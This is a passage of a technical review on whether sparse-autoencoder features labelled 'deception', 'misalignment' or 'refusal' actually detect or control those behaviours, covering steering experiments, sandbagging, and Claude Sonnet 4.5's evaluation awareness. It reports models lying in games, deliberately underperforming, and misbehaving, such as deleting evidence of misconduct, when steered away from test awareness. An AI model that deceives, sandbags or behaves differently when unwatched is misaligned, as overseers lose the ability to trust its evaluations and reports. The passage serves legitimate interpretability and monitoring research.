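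Those four features come from the dictionary of an 8B Llama model, but the responses the team classified came from the 70B model. If the 8B model only processed those responses, as the description suggests, the clusters reflect differences in the text rather than a decision to break the rules.

The comparison doesn't isolate deception either. A model can make an illegal trade without lying about it, and the classification doesn't account for whether it hid anything. A better test would keep the format and the order the same, and vary only whether the source of information is legal and whether the report to the manager is honest. It should also measure accuracy on new responses, because with about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will separate any two groups by chance.

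### The same kind of label in another game

Labelled features did better in *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a study named after another game of hidden roles. In the game, two impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting caught, and the players hold meetings to vote out suspects. The models received only the rules, with no suggested tactics.

The researchers first found the Goodfire features whose activations differed most between answers the model gave when told to pretend to be honest and when told to pretend to be dishonest. They then used AUC to measure how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates in the game. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a value well below that means the feature tends to rank the two groups in the opposite order from the one expected.

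| Label (some shortened) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other features about honesty, transparency or humility | 0.500 each |
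| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Someone choosing a feature by its label could have picked either the second or the last. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the last one may fire when a player analyses deception, which would fit crewmates working out who is lying. If so, the feature tracks deception as a topic, and a monitor built on it would flag those crewmates. The four scores of exactly 0.500 are what a feature would get if it never fired.

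The two high scores are limited evidence that the features detect lying, because the test measured how well they identified a player's role. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, and their instructions and available actions differ from the crewmates'. A feature could score well by responding to the word "impostor", a possibility the researchers raise.

Steering with the top features failed here as well. Small changes left the impostors acting normally, and large ones made them hallucinate. This agrees with DeLeeuw and colleagues' result, but both teams used Goodfire's features for the same model, so the two results are only partly independent.

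### Role-played lies

These games may not involve the deception that a deception feature is supposed to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent. Its provisional evidence comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Of the several models tested, the larger and newer ones generally found most of the settings in the prompts unconvincing.

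A model playing a role may still represent what it says as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured how the models represented outdated beliefs using a truth probe, a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on these representations. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the probe score for outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 is a typical true one.

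A signal of falsehood might therefore survive in Secret Agenda even without intent to mislead. But the comparison is loose, since Sturgeon and colleagues tested facts about the world, while "I am a Snail" is false only because the prompt assigned a different role.

The order to win creates another difference, because a model that lies to win is following an instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing detectors strongly track properties that only correlate with truth in their training data, such as instruction-following. A feature with the same weakness could fail to activate when the model lies under orders.

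### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Results from instructed lies may not carry over to spontaneous ones if a model represents the two differently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared them in Llama 3.1 70B, using directions and classifiers rather than SAE features. Each system prompt described a scenario and gave a true fact, which the user then asked about. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive, by saying something false or by omitting what mattered. In the spontaneous version, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and a language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

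For each setting, Luikham calculated a "deception direction" from the average difference between the activations of deceptive and honest responses. The similarity of two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 35, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the two kinds of deception share something real, but most of each direction is its own. (Squaring the cosines gives the shared part: about 27% and 19%.)

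These figures come from the response tokens. At the last prompt token, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008.

Classifiers show more clearly how much worse a detector can get at recognising responses when the setting changes. Luikham trained a three-way classifier in one setting and tested it in the other. The table gives the share of responses in each class that it recognised.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
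|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

The classifier trained on instructed lies almost never mislabelled an honest answer, but it missed most of the spontaneous deception. A simpler classifier that only separated honest from deceptive responses transferred better. After training on instructed prompts, it reached 89% on spontaneous responses, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous responses.

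Golechha and Garriga-Alonso selected features by contrasting instructed honesty with instructed dishonesty, which may favour features that respond to the instruction. Their two best features carried over to a game without that instruction, so the method can work. But an "honesty" feature that perfectly separates instructed answers could still miss lies the model wasn't told to tell.

Steering transferred the other way, with instructed directions generally working better. On spontaneous prompts where the model had fabricated, subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one turned 86% honest. The average for random directions was 35%, so disturbing the model at all often removes a lie. The sample was small (the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29), but both results are far above the random average. Lying in a 70B Llama model evidently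 can be suppressed, so the failure in Secret Agenda has more to do with the features and settings used there than with lying itself.

The study covers one model, and even its "spontaneous" scenarios are staged, with incentives that another language model wrote. The judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. Still, the results make it unlikely that this model represents all deception with a single feature that only needs the right label. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, based on detectors for different types of deception.

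### Why a feature might stay silent

If the silence in Gemma Scope is real, at least four explanations could account for it, and they call for different remedies.

The label may be wrong because the feature tracks deception only as a topic, not the act of lying. Two observations support this explanation: the feature that pointed the wrong way in Among Us, and the difference between "falsehoods in political speech" and a false political speech. The remedy is a better label or another feature.

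**The researchers may have looked at the wrong layer or token.** *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared average SAE activations at every layer when models were told to judge simple statements honestly or dishonestly. The difference peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Luikham's classifiers worked best at layer 35 of 80, and the successful steering used layers 19 to 32. Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers layer 50, which may be too late to stop a lie already determined in earlier layers. The choice of token also matters. A classifier for spontaneous deception scored 93% on the response but only 53% at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

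**The dictionary learned from other text.** An SAE trained on web text may have no feature for an assistant's own lies. This can't be the whole explanation, because Long and colleagues found features in public dictionaries that were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. They didn't label these features or test their effect on the output. Since the prompts contained words such as "dishonest" and "deceptive", the features may respond to the instruction rather than the lie.

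**The concept is spread over many features.** Suppose a lie adds a signal of strength 10 to the activations, divided equally among 20 perpendicular features. Each receives $10/\sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$. If each feature has a cut-off of 3, none fires. With a cut-off of 1, all 20 fire weakly, and switching off one removes only 5% of the signal's squared length. Spreading of this kind would explain why steering single features failed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) offers indirect support. In Gemma 2 27B, detectors using many SAE features together found deception about as well as detectors using the raw activations, though usually no better.

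A researcher can tell these explanations apart by training three simple detectors on the same lies and honest answers: one on a layer's raw activations, one on all the SAE features at that layer, and one on the labelled feature alone. If the raw-activation detector fails, the researcher has chosen the wrong layer or token, or there is nothing to find. If it works but the detector on all the SAE features fails, the SAE has lost the signal. If only the labelled feature's detector fails, the researcher can remove features from the full set one at a time to see how many are needed. A detector that still works with only one or two unexpected features suggests that the label is wrong. If it needs dozens, the concept is probably spread across the dictionary.

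## Steering tests of deception and misalignment features

A detector trained on a model's lies can find a signal that accompanies lying, but only steering can show whether that signal helps cause the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly failed to stop a model from lying in Secret Agenda by steering its features. Other teams report large effects from steering features with similar labels, and in one case an identical label. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team steered, what it compared the results with, and what it counted as deception.

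### Four ways to change a feature

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activations $x$, and the model's later layers then work from the changed vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The methods differ only in how they set $\alpha$. Suppose a feature's highest activation in a large text sample is 8. The table shows what each method does on a token where the feature's activation $f_i$ is 3 and on a token where it is $0$.

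| Method | Rule for $\alpha$ | Example | Change at activation 3 | Change at activation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The same value everywhere | Add 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Clamping to a value $c$ | $c - f_i$ | Clamp to 5 times the maximum (40) | +37 | +40 |
| Scaling by a factor $s$ | $(s-1) f_i$ | Multiply by 5 | +12 | 0 |
| Ablation | $-f_i$ | Set to zero | −3 | 0 |

Scaling or ablating a feature has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. If a "deception" feature never fires while a model lies, ablating it can't change the lie, and the experiment adds no information beyond the activations themselves. Addition and clamping can force a feature onto tokens where it would never fire, or push it below zero, so the model may end up with activations unlike any it produces on its own.

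Clamping this feature to 2 would raise it on the silent token and lower it on the active one, so the same setting would both amplify and suppress the feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids this by using addition instead of clamping.

Steering strength is measured in different units, so a strength of 1 may be mild on one scale and extreme on another. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's maximum activation, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds or subtracts twice that maximum. Goodfire's dashboard used a scale from −1 to +1.

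### What a fair test needs

A test should cover a range of steering strengths, because steering a model too weakly has no effect and steering it too strongly makes its output incoherent. Templeton and colleagues found that clamping a feature to 100 times its maximum activation typically made Claude 3 Sonnet produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. An effect that begins within the feature's normal range and grows with steering strength is much better evidence for a label than an effect at one extreme setting.

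The same pushes should also go through unrelated features. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a forum study of Llama 3.3 70B, shows why. The researchers told the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 hand-picked features and measured how much of the loss came back:

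$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

Some features related to evaluations and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) restored part of the accuracy, and they generally did better than unrelated features. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Any disturbance may help a little. The questions have four options, so steering that made the model guess at random would raise its accuracy to 25% and count as a 22% recovery.

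Steering along random directions can also harm a model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared features with random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount, and the random directions reduced the model's normal variety of words by a third. A control therefore has to change the activations by about as much as the feature does, and the useful comparison is between the effects of the feature and the control, rather than between steered and unsteered output.

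Steering tests should also check whether the model's responses stay coherent. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports no usable steering strength for one murder-related feature, because the model's responses broke down before the murder rate came close to zero. Leaving broken responses out of the count can hide this problem, and the sandbagging study's metric ignores invalid answers. If a steered model gave only 200 readable answers to 1,000 questions and got 100 of them right, the metric would report 50% accuracy and 80% recovery, even though the sandbagging model had given 156 correct answers before steering.

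A steering test should also measure something other than whether the model uses words from the label. Turning up a "deception" feature will often make a model write about deception, but that doesn't show that the feature makes it deceive. A better measure is whether the model's report of a test run matches the log.

Steering a feature can have different effects in different contexts, so a test on one hand-picked prompt can't show whether the effect is consistent. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, on passages where the feature fired strongly, passages where it didn't fire, and random passages. For each feature, he measured whether steering shifted the next-token predictions in the same direction each time, and how many other features changed. He could partly predict both before steering from statistics such as how closely other features' directions crowd the feature's own.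 In GPT-2 small, the features he predicted to be "clean" had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In the other three models, only one of the two measures was clearly better.

### Demonstrations in Claude 3 Sonnet

The early positive results had few of these safeguards. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for secrecy or discreetness to five times its maximum and gave Claude 3 Sonnet a scratchpad to think in. The model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Clamping a feature for unsafe code to the same level made the model write a buffer overflow, which is a security bug. A scam-email feature could make it write a scam it would normally refuse.

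In another demonstration, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, although a model of this kind can't delete something that is still in its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

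These were single demonstrations, with no success rates and no random features for comparison. The researchers suspect that they had to steer far outside the normal range because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, while steering changes only one. That is plausible, but it means the demonstrations show how the model can behave under steering it would never receive in use, not whether the secrecy feature contributes to the lies the model tells on its own.

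The forgotten-word result is also more impressive than the secrecy result. It has nothing to do with the vocabulary of inner conflict and used weaker steering, whereas a scratchpad full of plans to keep a secret is close to the secrecy feature's label.

It is still unclear, though, how the label in that case relates to the feature's effect. The feature's top examples show people torn over a decision, so nobody searching the labels for a feature that controls honesty would have chosen it. The team found it by checking which features were active just before a false reply. It may represent a conflict between obeying the request and telling the truth. It may also just make the model write like someone having second thoughts, which on this prompt happens to lead to a confession. Testing a prompt that the model first answers honestly would help distinguish these explanations, since second thoughts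 could then lead it away from the truth.

### Features that read and features that write

Labels come mostly from the text on which a feature fires, while steering measures how the feature changes the text the model writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested whether features that fire on a clear pattern in the input also have a clear effect on the output, and found that they seldom do.

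They began with the logit lens, a method that multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens it would promote most directly. They took the top 20 tokens for each feature and calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the feature up strongly. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list in the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and computed

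$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When steered strongly with this feature, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it made the model describe a girl whose "hair [was] a mess", in otherwise normal prose.

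Across thousands of random features in two Gemma models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores were common in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of list tokens in the steered text, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

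Arad and colleagues claim that filtering SAE features improves steering two- to threefold. This is true on AxBench, an outside benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2, relative to the SAE results that AxBench's creators had published. The gain over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

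A failed steering test doesn't refute a safety label that describes what a feature detects in the text. A search of top-activating examples could also miss a feature that pushes the model towards deception.

However, the output score is a poor measure of such features. A feature scores highly when it promotes particular words, but a model can lie without using any words about deception. This may partly explain the middle layers' low scores. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B are from middle layers, so the score is weak evidence of whether their safety features can change behaviour.

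Choosing features by how well they separate two sets of text can also miss features that are useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the features with the best statistical scores weren't the best set for steering. Some lower-scoring features steered about as well, apparently because one concept had split into several features with similar directions.

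### Choosing features by their estimated effect

Steering every feature in a large dictionary would take too long, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two ways of choosing at OpenAI. ("Latent" is another word for feature.)

Their misaligned model was one that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and which then misbehaved in unrelated areas as well. The older method ranks features by how much their activations differ between this model and an aligned one. The newer method, attribution, uses only the misaligned model. From prompts that sometimes led to good answers and sometimes to bad ones, the researchers collected 35 pairs of answers and estimated how much each feature had helped to produce each answer:

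$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which measures how the loss on the answer would change if the activations moved slightly. If the activations are 2 units above average along a feature's direction and the gradient along it is −0.3, the attribution is 0.6, meaning that the answer's loss would rise by about 0.6 if the feature were at its average. A feature that is 5 units above average but has zero gradient has an attribution of zero.

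Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. Comparing the activations therefore can't show which features favoured the bad answer.

The attribution estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same over the whole change, which is often untrue for large changes. Still, on two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect of ablating a feature, compared with 0.12 for the feature's activation. Attribution therefore explained about 66% of the variation in the effect, and activation about 1.4%. If this holds more widely, the strength of a feature's activation is almost no guide to its effect.

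Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with the top 100 features from each method and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the attribution features could push the misaligned model towards good behaviour or an aligned model towards bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They also included the typical range of effects from random features for comparison. A second case, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs, gave the same result.

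The logit lens linked many of the top attribution features to sinister words, including "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker", "satan" and "immoral". But the feature that ranked first by attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation shows how much a label can differ from a feature's effect. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. GPT-5 summarised its top-activating examples as long political argument about policy, governance and ideology, but described the feature from its steered output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named it "provocative".

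Someone searching the dictionary for misalignment features would have skipped one labelled "political argumentation", even though the label correctly described the text on which the feature fired. "Provocative" is a better label for steering, but it may be a worse one for monitoring, because a monitor using this feature would flag a lot of heated political text.

Part of the 53% could be a change of style, since a grader may mark violent, over-the-top writing as misaligned even if the model has no harmful aim. The result for undesirable validation is harder to explain by style, though an excited tone might also make a model agree too readily.

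### The 112 "deception" features

With attribution, researchers choose features before the steering test. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used steering to choose them, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates the computation of one part of a layer instead of reconstructing a vector. This makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another. Lim and colleagues used ready-made transcoders for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each of their 100 prompts contained a secret word, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. They counted an answer as deceptive unless it revealed the word.

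This definition of deception is odd because a model that politely declines to reveal the word is following its instructions and misleading nobody. "Otherwise" also covers gibberish, so steering that broke the model could be mistaken for steering that made it deceptive.

The researchers started from tokens such as "hidden" and "confidential" and traced connected features related to concealment, secrecy or negation. They steered these features and kept each one that flipped an answer. The final list has 112 entries, but one feature appears under three names and two others appear twice, which leaves 108 distinct features. Most of the labels are variations on "secret", "hiding" or "privacy", and only two contain the word "deception".

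The main experiment steered the ten features that occurred in the most prompts. Turning them down made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the word on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word on 50% of the prompts where it had withheld it. A feature group that controlled concealment shouldn't increase disclosure when turned up. The experiment tested only one steering strength, so it doesn't show whether weaker steering would have had a more consistent effect.

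The controls were 100 groups of ten random features. According to the paper, these came from "the feature dictionary", its term for its list of deception features. If so, the comparison shows that the ten most common features on the list have more effect than random groups from the same list, but not that features about secrecy have more effect than features about unrelated topics.

Even that narrower comparison isn't quite fair. The paper's formula adds or subtracts five times a feature's own activation, so an active feature goes to 6 or −4 times its normal level and an inactive one stays at zero. The top ten features appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts. The control features appeared less often, so on many prompts they may have had little activation to scale.

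In a follow-up test, turning down just two features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made the model reveal the word on 100% of the relevant prompts, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 other pairs from the top ten. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both experiments. But the method it describes ranks the result among the control groups, which can't give a p-value below about 0.01 with 100 groups or 0.03 with 28.

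A more serious problem is that choosing and testing features on the same prompts is circular. If a team tested 1,000 features unrelated to deception, and each had a 10% chance of flipping an unstable answer, about 100 would pass. A later test on the same prompts would confirm that those features flip answers. To avoid this, a team should choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another. It should draw control features from the whole dictionary and match them to the chosen features by how often and how strongly they fire.

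The 100% figure is the most convincing, because a broken model wouldn't produce a random string such as "xhf2l1jk" by accident. But the effect has a simpler explanation than an internal mechanism for deception. The features respond to words such as "hidden" in the instruction. Setting them to −4 times their normal level may stop the model from processing the instruction to keep the word secret, so it would reveal the word when asked.

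### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A wrong label matters most when a conclusion about a model depends on it. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* contains an example. The model behaved very well in safety tests but often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic wanted to know whether it would behave worse if it believed the situations were real.

Anthropic looked for features that had become more active on these tests during training and picked four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Staff wrote these four labels by hand in place of automated ones. They added six more features, with labels such as "fantasy / fiction" and "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic interpreted the group as "evaluation awareness", though none of the ten features had that label.

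The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and it said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time. Steering against any of the features significantly reduced such remarks. Steering against some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

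This case has the best controls in this section. Anthropic also steered with ten random features at the same strength, which reduced the remarks less and produced no misconduct. The team then built four directions without the SAE by subtracting the activations on one short prompt from those on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". These directions don't depend on anyone's reading of top examples, and steering against them had similar effects.

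Ten random features is a small sample. If one feature in ten could cause misconduct at this strength, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. Anthropic also chose the strength by trial and error, to get the largest visible effects without too much degradation, and excluded garbled transcripts. It steered the random features at the strength that suited the others. The effect also varied by test, with only one or a few cases in 50 on research sabotage and none on financial crimes.

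Steering against the feature for "fake or suspicious content" may make the model less wary of wrongdoing rather than more convinced that the scenario is real. The feature promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which in a scenario about covering up payments describe the crime as well as the artificial setting. Either explanation fits Anthropic's report that the steered model mostly went along with harmful requests and leading scenarios. A feature for refusals and cautious language also ranks second in Anthropic's list of the features that rose most on the tempting scenarios.

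Anthropic acknowledges that its steering directions might combine awareness of tests with good behaviour, which it calls an "uninteresting explanation". It considers this unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' examples refer to ethics.

If the features represent artificiality, the model's good test results depend partly on its detecting that it is being tested, and it will behave worse in real use. If they represent wariness of fraud, that wariness will also be present in real use, and the tests are more trustworthy than the experiment suggests.

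Anthropic could test whether these features affect the model's judgement of wrongdoing by steering against them while the model sorts real phishing emails from ordinary ones. If the model starts to miss the phishing emails, the features do affect that judgement. As a further control, Anthropic could steer against features that are equally active on the scenarios but unrelated to fiction or ethics, such as the feature for colons in data files that the system card lists.

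### Claims of experience in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew a more surprising conclusion from steering, but with weaker controls. They told models to focus on their own focusing, then asked about their experience. Most of the models tested described some kind of experience after this prompt but denied having any after ordinary prompts.

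This could have been role-play, so the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features for deception and role-play. The six features they present include "tactical deception and misdirection methods", "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They gave the model the self-focus prompt and then asked it, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?"

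The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials when two to four of the features were turned down together, and in 16% when they were turned up. Each of the six features also had this effect on its own, across steering strengths from −0.6 to +0.6. Berg and colleagues reason that if the model were pretending when it made these claims, turning up deception and role-play should have made the claims more frequent. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be role-playing its denials.

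That argument works only if the features control the model's honesty. The evidence offered for this is the model's performance on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44% truthfully with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. This is a real difference on an outcome unrelated to consciousness, and it went in the same direction in 28 of 29 categories. But a false answer isn't necessarily a lie, and without the unsteered model's score, it isn't clear whether turning the features down made the model more truthful or turning them up merely damaged it.

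Under three other prompts used as controls, the model made no claims of experience whether the features were turned up or down, so steering doesn't produce such claims by itself. The team also tested whether the features simply weaken the model's safety training, using requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. They found no systematic effect, although the average toxicity score rose from 1.00 to 2.05, on a scale from 1 to 5, when they turned the features up. Several of the other scores were already too close to the minimum to fall much.

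The study reports no control with random or unrelated features, which is a serious omission after the emoticon result on the same model. The published answers also suggest priming. With the features turned up, the model wrote that it was "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and that its words were "a fabrication of awareness". Both denials are also about pretence. If the features bring that topic into the model's writing, the model will tend to call its consciousness a pretence when asked whether it is conscious. Turning the features down would reduce the topic's influence and leave the self-focus prompt to shape the answer. Neither effect would show which answer the model represents as true.

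*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) favours a related explanation, which Berg and colleagues list among their study's limitations. The model may produce claims of experience by drawing on the many human self-descriptions in its training data, without representing this as a performance. Deception features would then not be expected to fire on these claims, even if the claims were false.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used a different method in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and used classifiers on the models' activations to look for beliefs that differed from the answers. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. If the denials were role-play, the classifiers might have detected it, though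 a classifier trained on other kinds of statement could miss it.

If the "deception" label is wrong, the argument about honesty needs other evidence. Nobody knows whether the model has experiences, so the team could start with questions about the model that do have known answers, such as whether it has a body or can remember yesterday's conversations, and ask them after the same self-focus prompt. If turning the features down makes the model claim to have a body, it isn't becoming more honest about itself. Features for theatre, fiction and illusions would make a good comparison group, because they share the topic of pretence but not the supposed link to lying.

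### What a null or a positive result can mean

When steering a feature doesn't change a model's behavior, redundancy is often the first explanation to rule out. Suppose a model lies whenever the signals from several features add up to more than 6, and five features contribute 2 each. Ablating any one of them leaves a total of 8, so the model still lies, but ablating three leaves 4, and it stops. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would conclude that none of the five has a causal effect on lying.

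*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports steering tests on whether a model declines questions it can't answer. Steering a single feature had no effect. Ablating 200 features together, 0.3% of the dictionary, had a far larger effect than ablating 200 random ones. But the ablation caused hallucinations rather than making the model a better judge of what it knows, so an intervention can have a much larger effect than random controls without having the intended one. "Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features" also found an effect that appeared only when the researchers steered several features at once, because otherwise the unchanged features compensated.

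Steering too weakly can also produce a null result. In the invented example, lowering one feature from 2 to −1 leaves a total of 7 and the model still lies, but lowering it to −3 leaves a total of 5 and the lie stops. A null result is therefore informative only if the team has increased the steering strength until the model was close to breaking down, and has also tried steering the related features together.

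A positive result can also mislead, because turning up a feature for a topic may do little more than prime the model, as a sentence about that topic in the prompt would. Researchers can easily check this by leaving the feature alone, adding the sentence, and seeing whether the behaviour changes in the same way. Ablation within the normal range is less likely to work by priming, since it only removes a signal that was already there. If a feature fires during a model's lies, and setting it to zero makes the model tell the truth in fluent prose while zeroing equally active features makes no difference, then the feature helps to cause those lies. None of the studies above has shown this for a feature labelled "deception".

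DeLeeuw and colleagues set the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 and +1, and Llama 3.3 70B lied about its party either way. Berg and colleagues used the same label, model and provider, so they very probably steered the same feature. In their tests, steering it alone, by smaller amounts, changed most of the model's answers about consciousness. Steering that works on one prompt may be too weak on another, especially one that orders the model to win at any cost. But the simplest explanation for both results is that the feature affects how the model talks about pretence, not whether it lies.

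## Telling harm features from refusal features

A feature whose top examples are about drugs, weapons and abuse could be any of three kinds. A harmful-topic feature fires on text about dangerous or illegal things, whatever the text's purpose. A harmful-request feature fires when someone asks the model for help with such things. A refusal feature fires when the model is about to decline and helps produce the refusal.

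A monitor based on a topic feature would flag historians and nurses, and one based on a refusal feature would tend to miss cases where the model helps with something it should have declined. The table shows where each kind of feature should fire.

| Text | Topic | Request | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry on methamphetamine | yes | no | no |
| A user asks how to make it, and the model declines | yes | yes | yes |
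| A user asks how to make it, and the model helps | yes | yes | no |
| A user lists symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, and the model declines | no | no | yes |

Web pages include plenty of text about harmful topics, such as encyclopedia entries, but almost no requests to a model. Chat transcripts contain requests, but a safety-trained model refuses most plainly harmful ones, so the topic, the request and the refusal usually appear together. Both sources therefore have few examples that would distinguish a feature for harmful requests from a feature for refusal.

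Templeton and colleagues found an ambiguous feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model how to synthesise methamphetamine, started its reply with "I", and used attribution to estimate which features contributed most to "cannot" as the next word. The top feature fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. These examples suggest that it represents a topic, and it can also contribute to refusals, as the attribution suggests, because later layers may turn a signal about the topic into a refusal. But the result is for a single prompt, and a feature that detects harmful requests could have produced it too.

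Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, measured how little top examples reveal about a feature's effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when it was turned down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the top examples alone. Adding a list of the later features that each feature influences improved the score to 0.381. The features in each group were deliberately hard to tell apart, but features that all fire on drugs and weapons would be hard to tell apart in the same way.

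### Topic features that cause refusals

If steering a feature produces a refusal, it could still be either a harm feature or a refusal feature, because topic features can cause refusals too. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) began with three harmless questions that Gemma 2 2B normally answers, including how to get a client to pay for a service. They then searched an early layer for features that would push the model towards its "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

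When they turned up a "scam" feature on the payment question, the model declined to explain how to scam people. When they turned up an "infectious disease" feature on a question about testing bacteria, it declined, citing a "potentially dangerous pathogen". When they added the refusal direction to the payment question, the model also refused, but it described charging for a service as "a legitimate business practice". The topic features seem to have changed how the model interpreted the request, while the refusal direction made it decline a request it still described as legitimate.

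This small study used three prompts, which the researchers wrote to be close to the border of what the model refuses. Random features had less effect on the refusal direction, which strengthens the evidence. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that a model may decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards, so the stated reasons are only indirect evidence.

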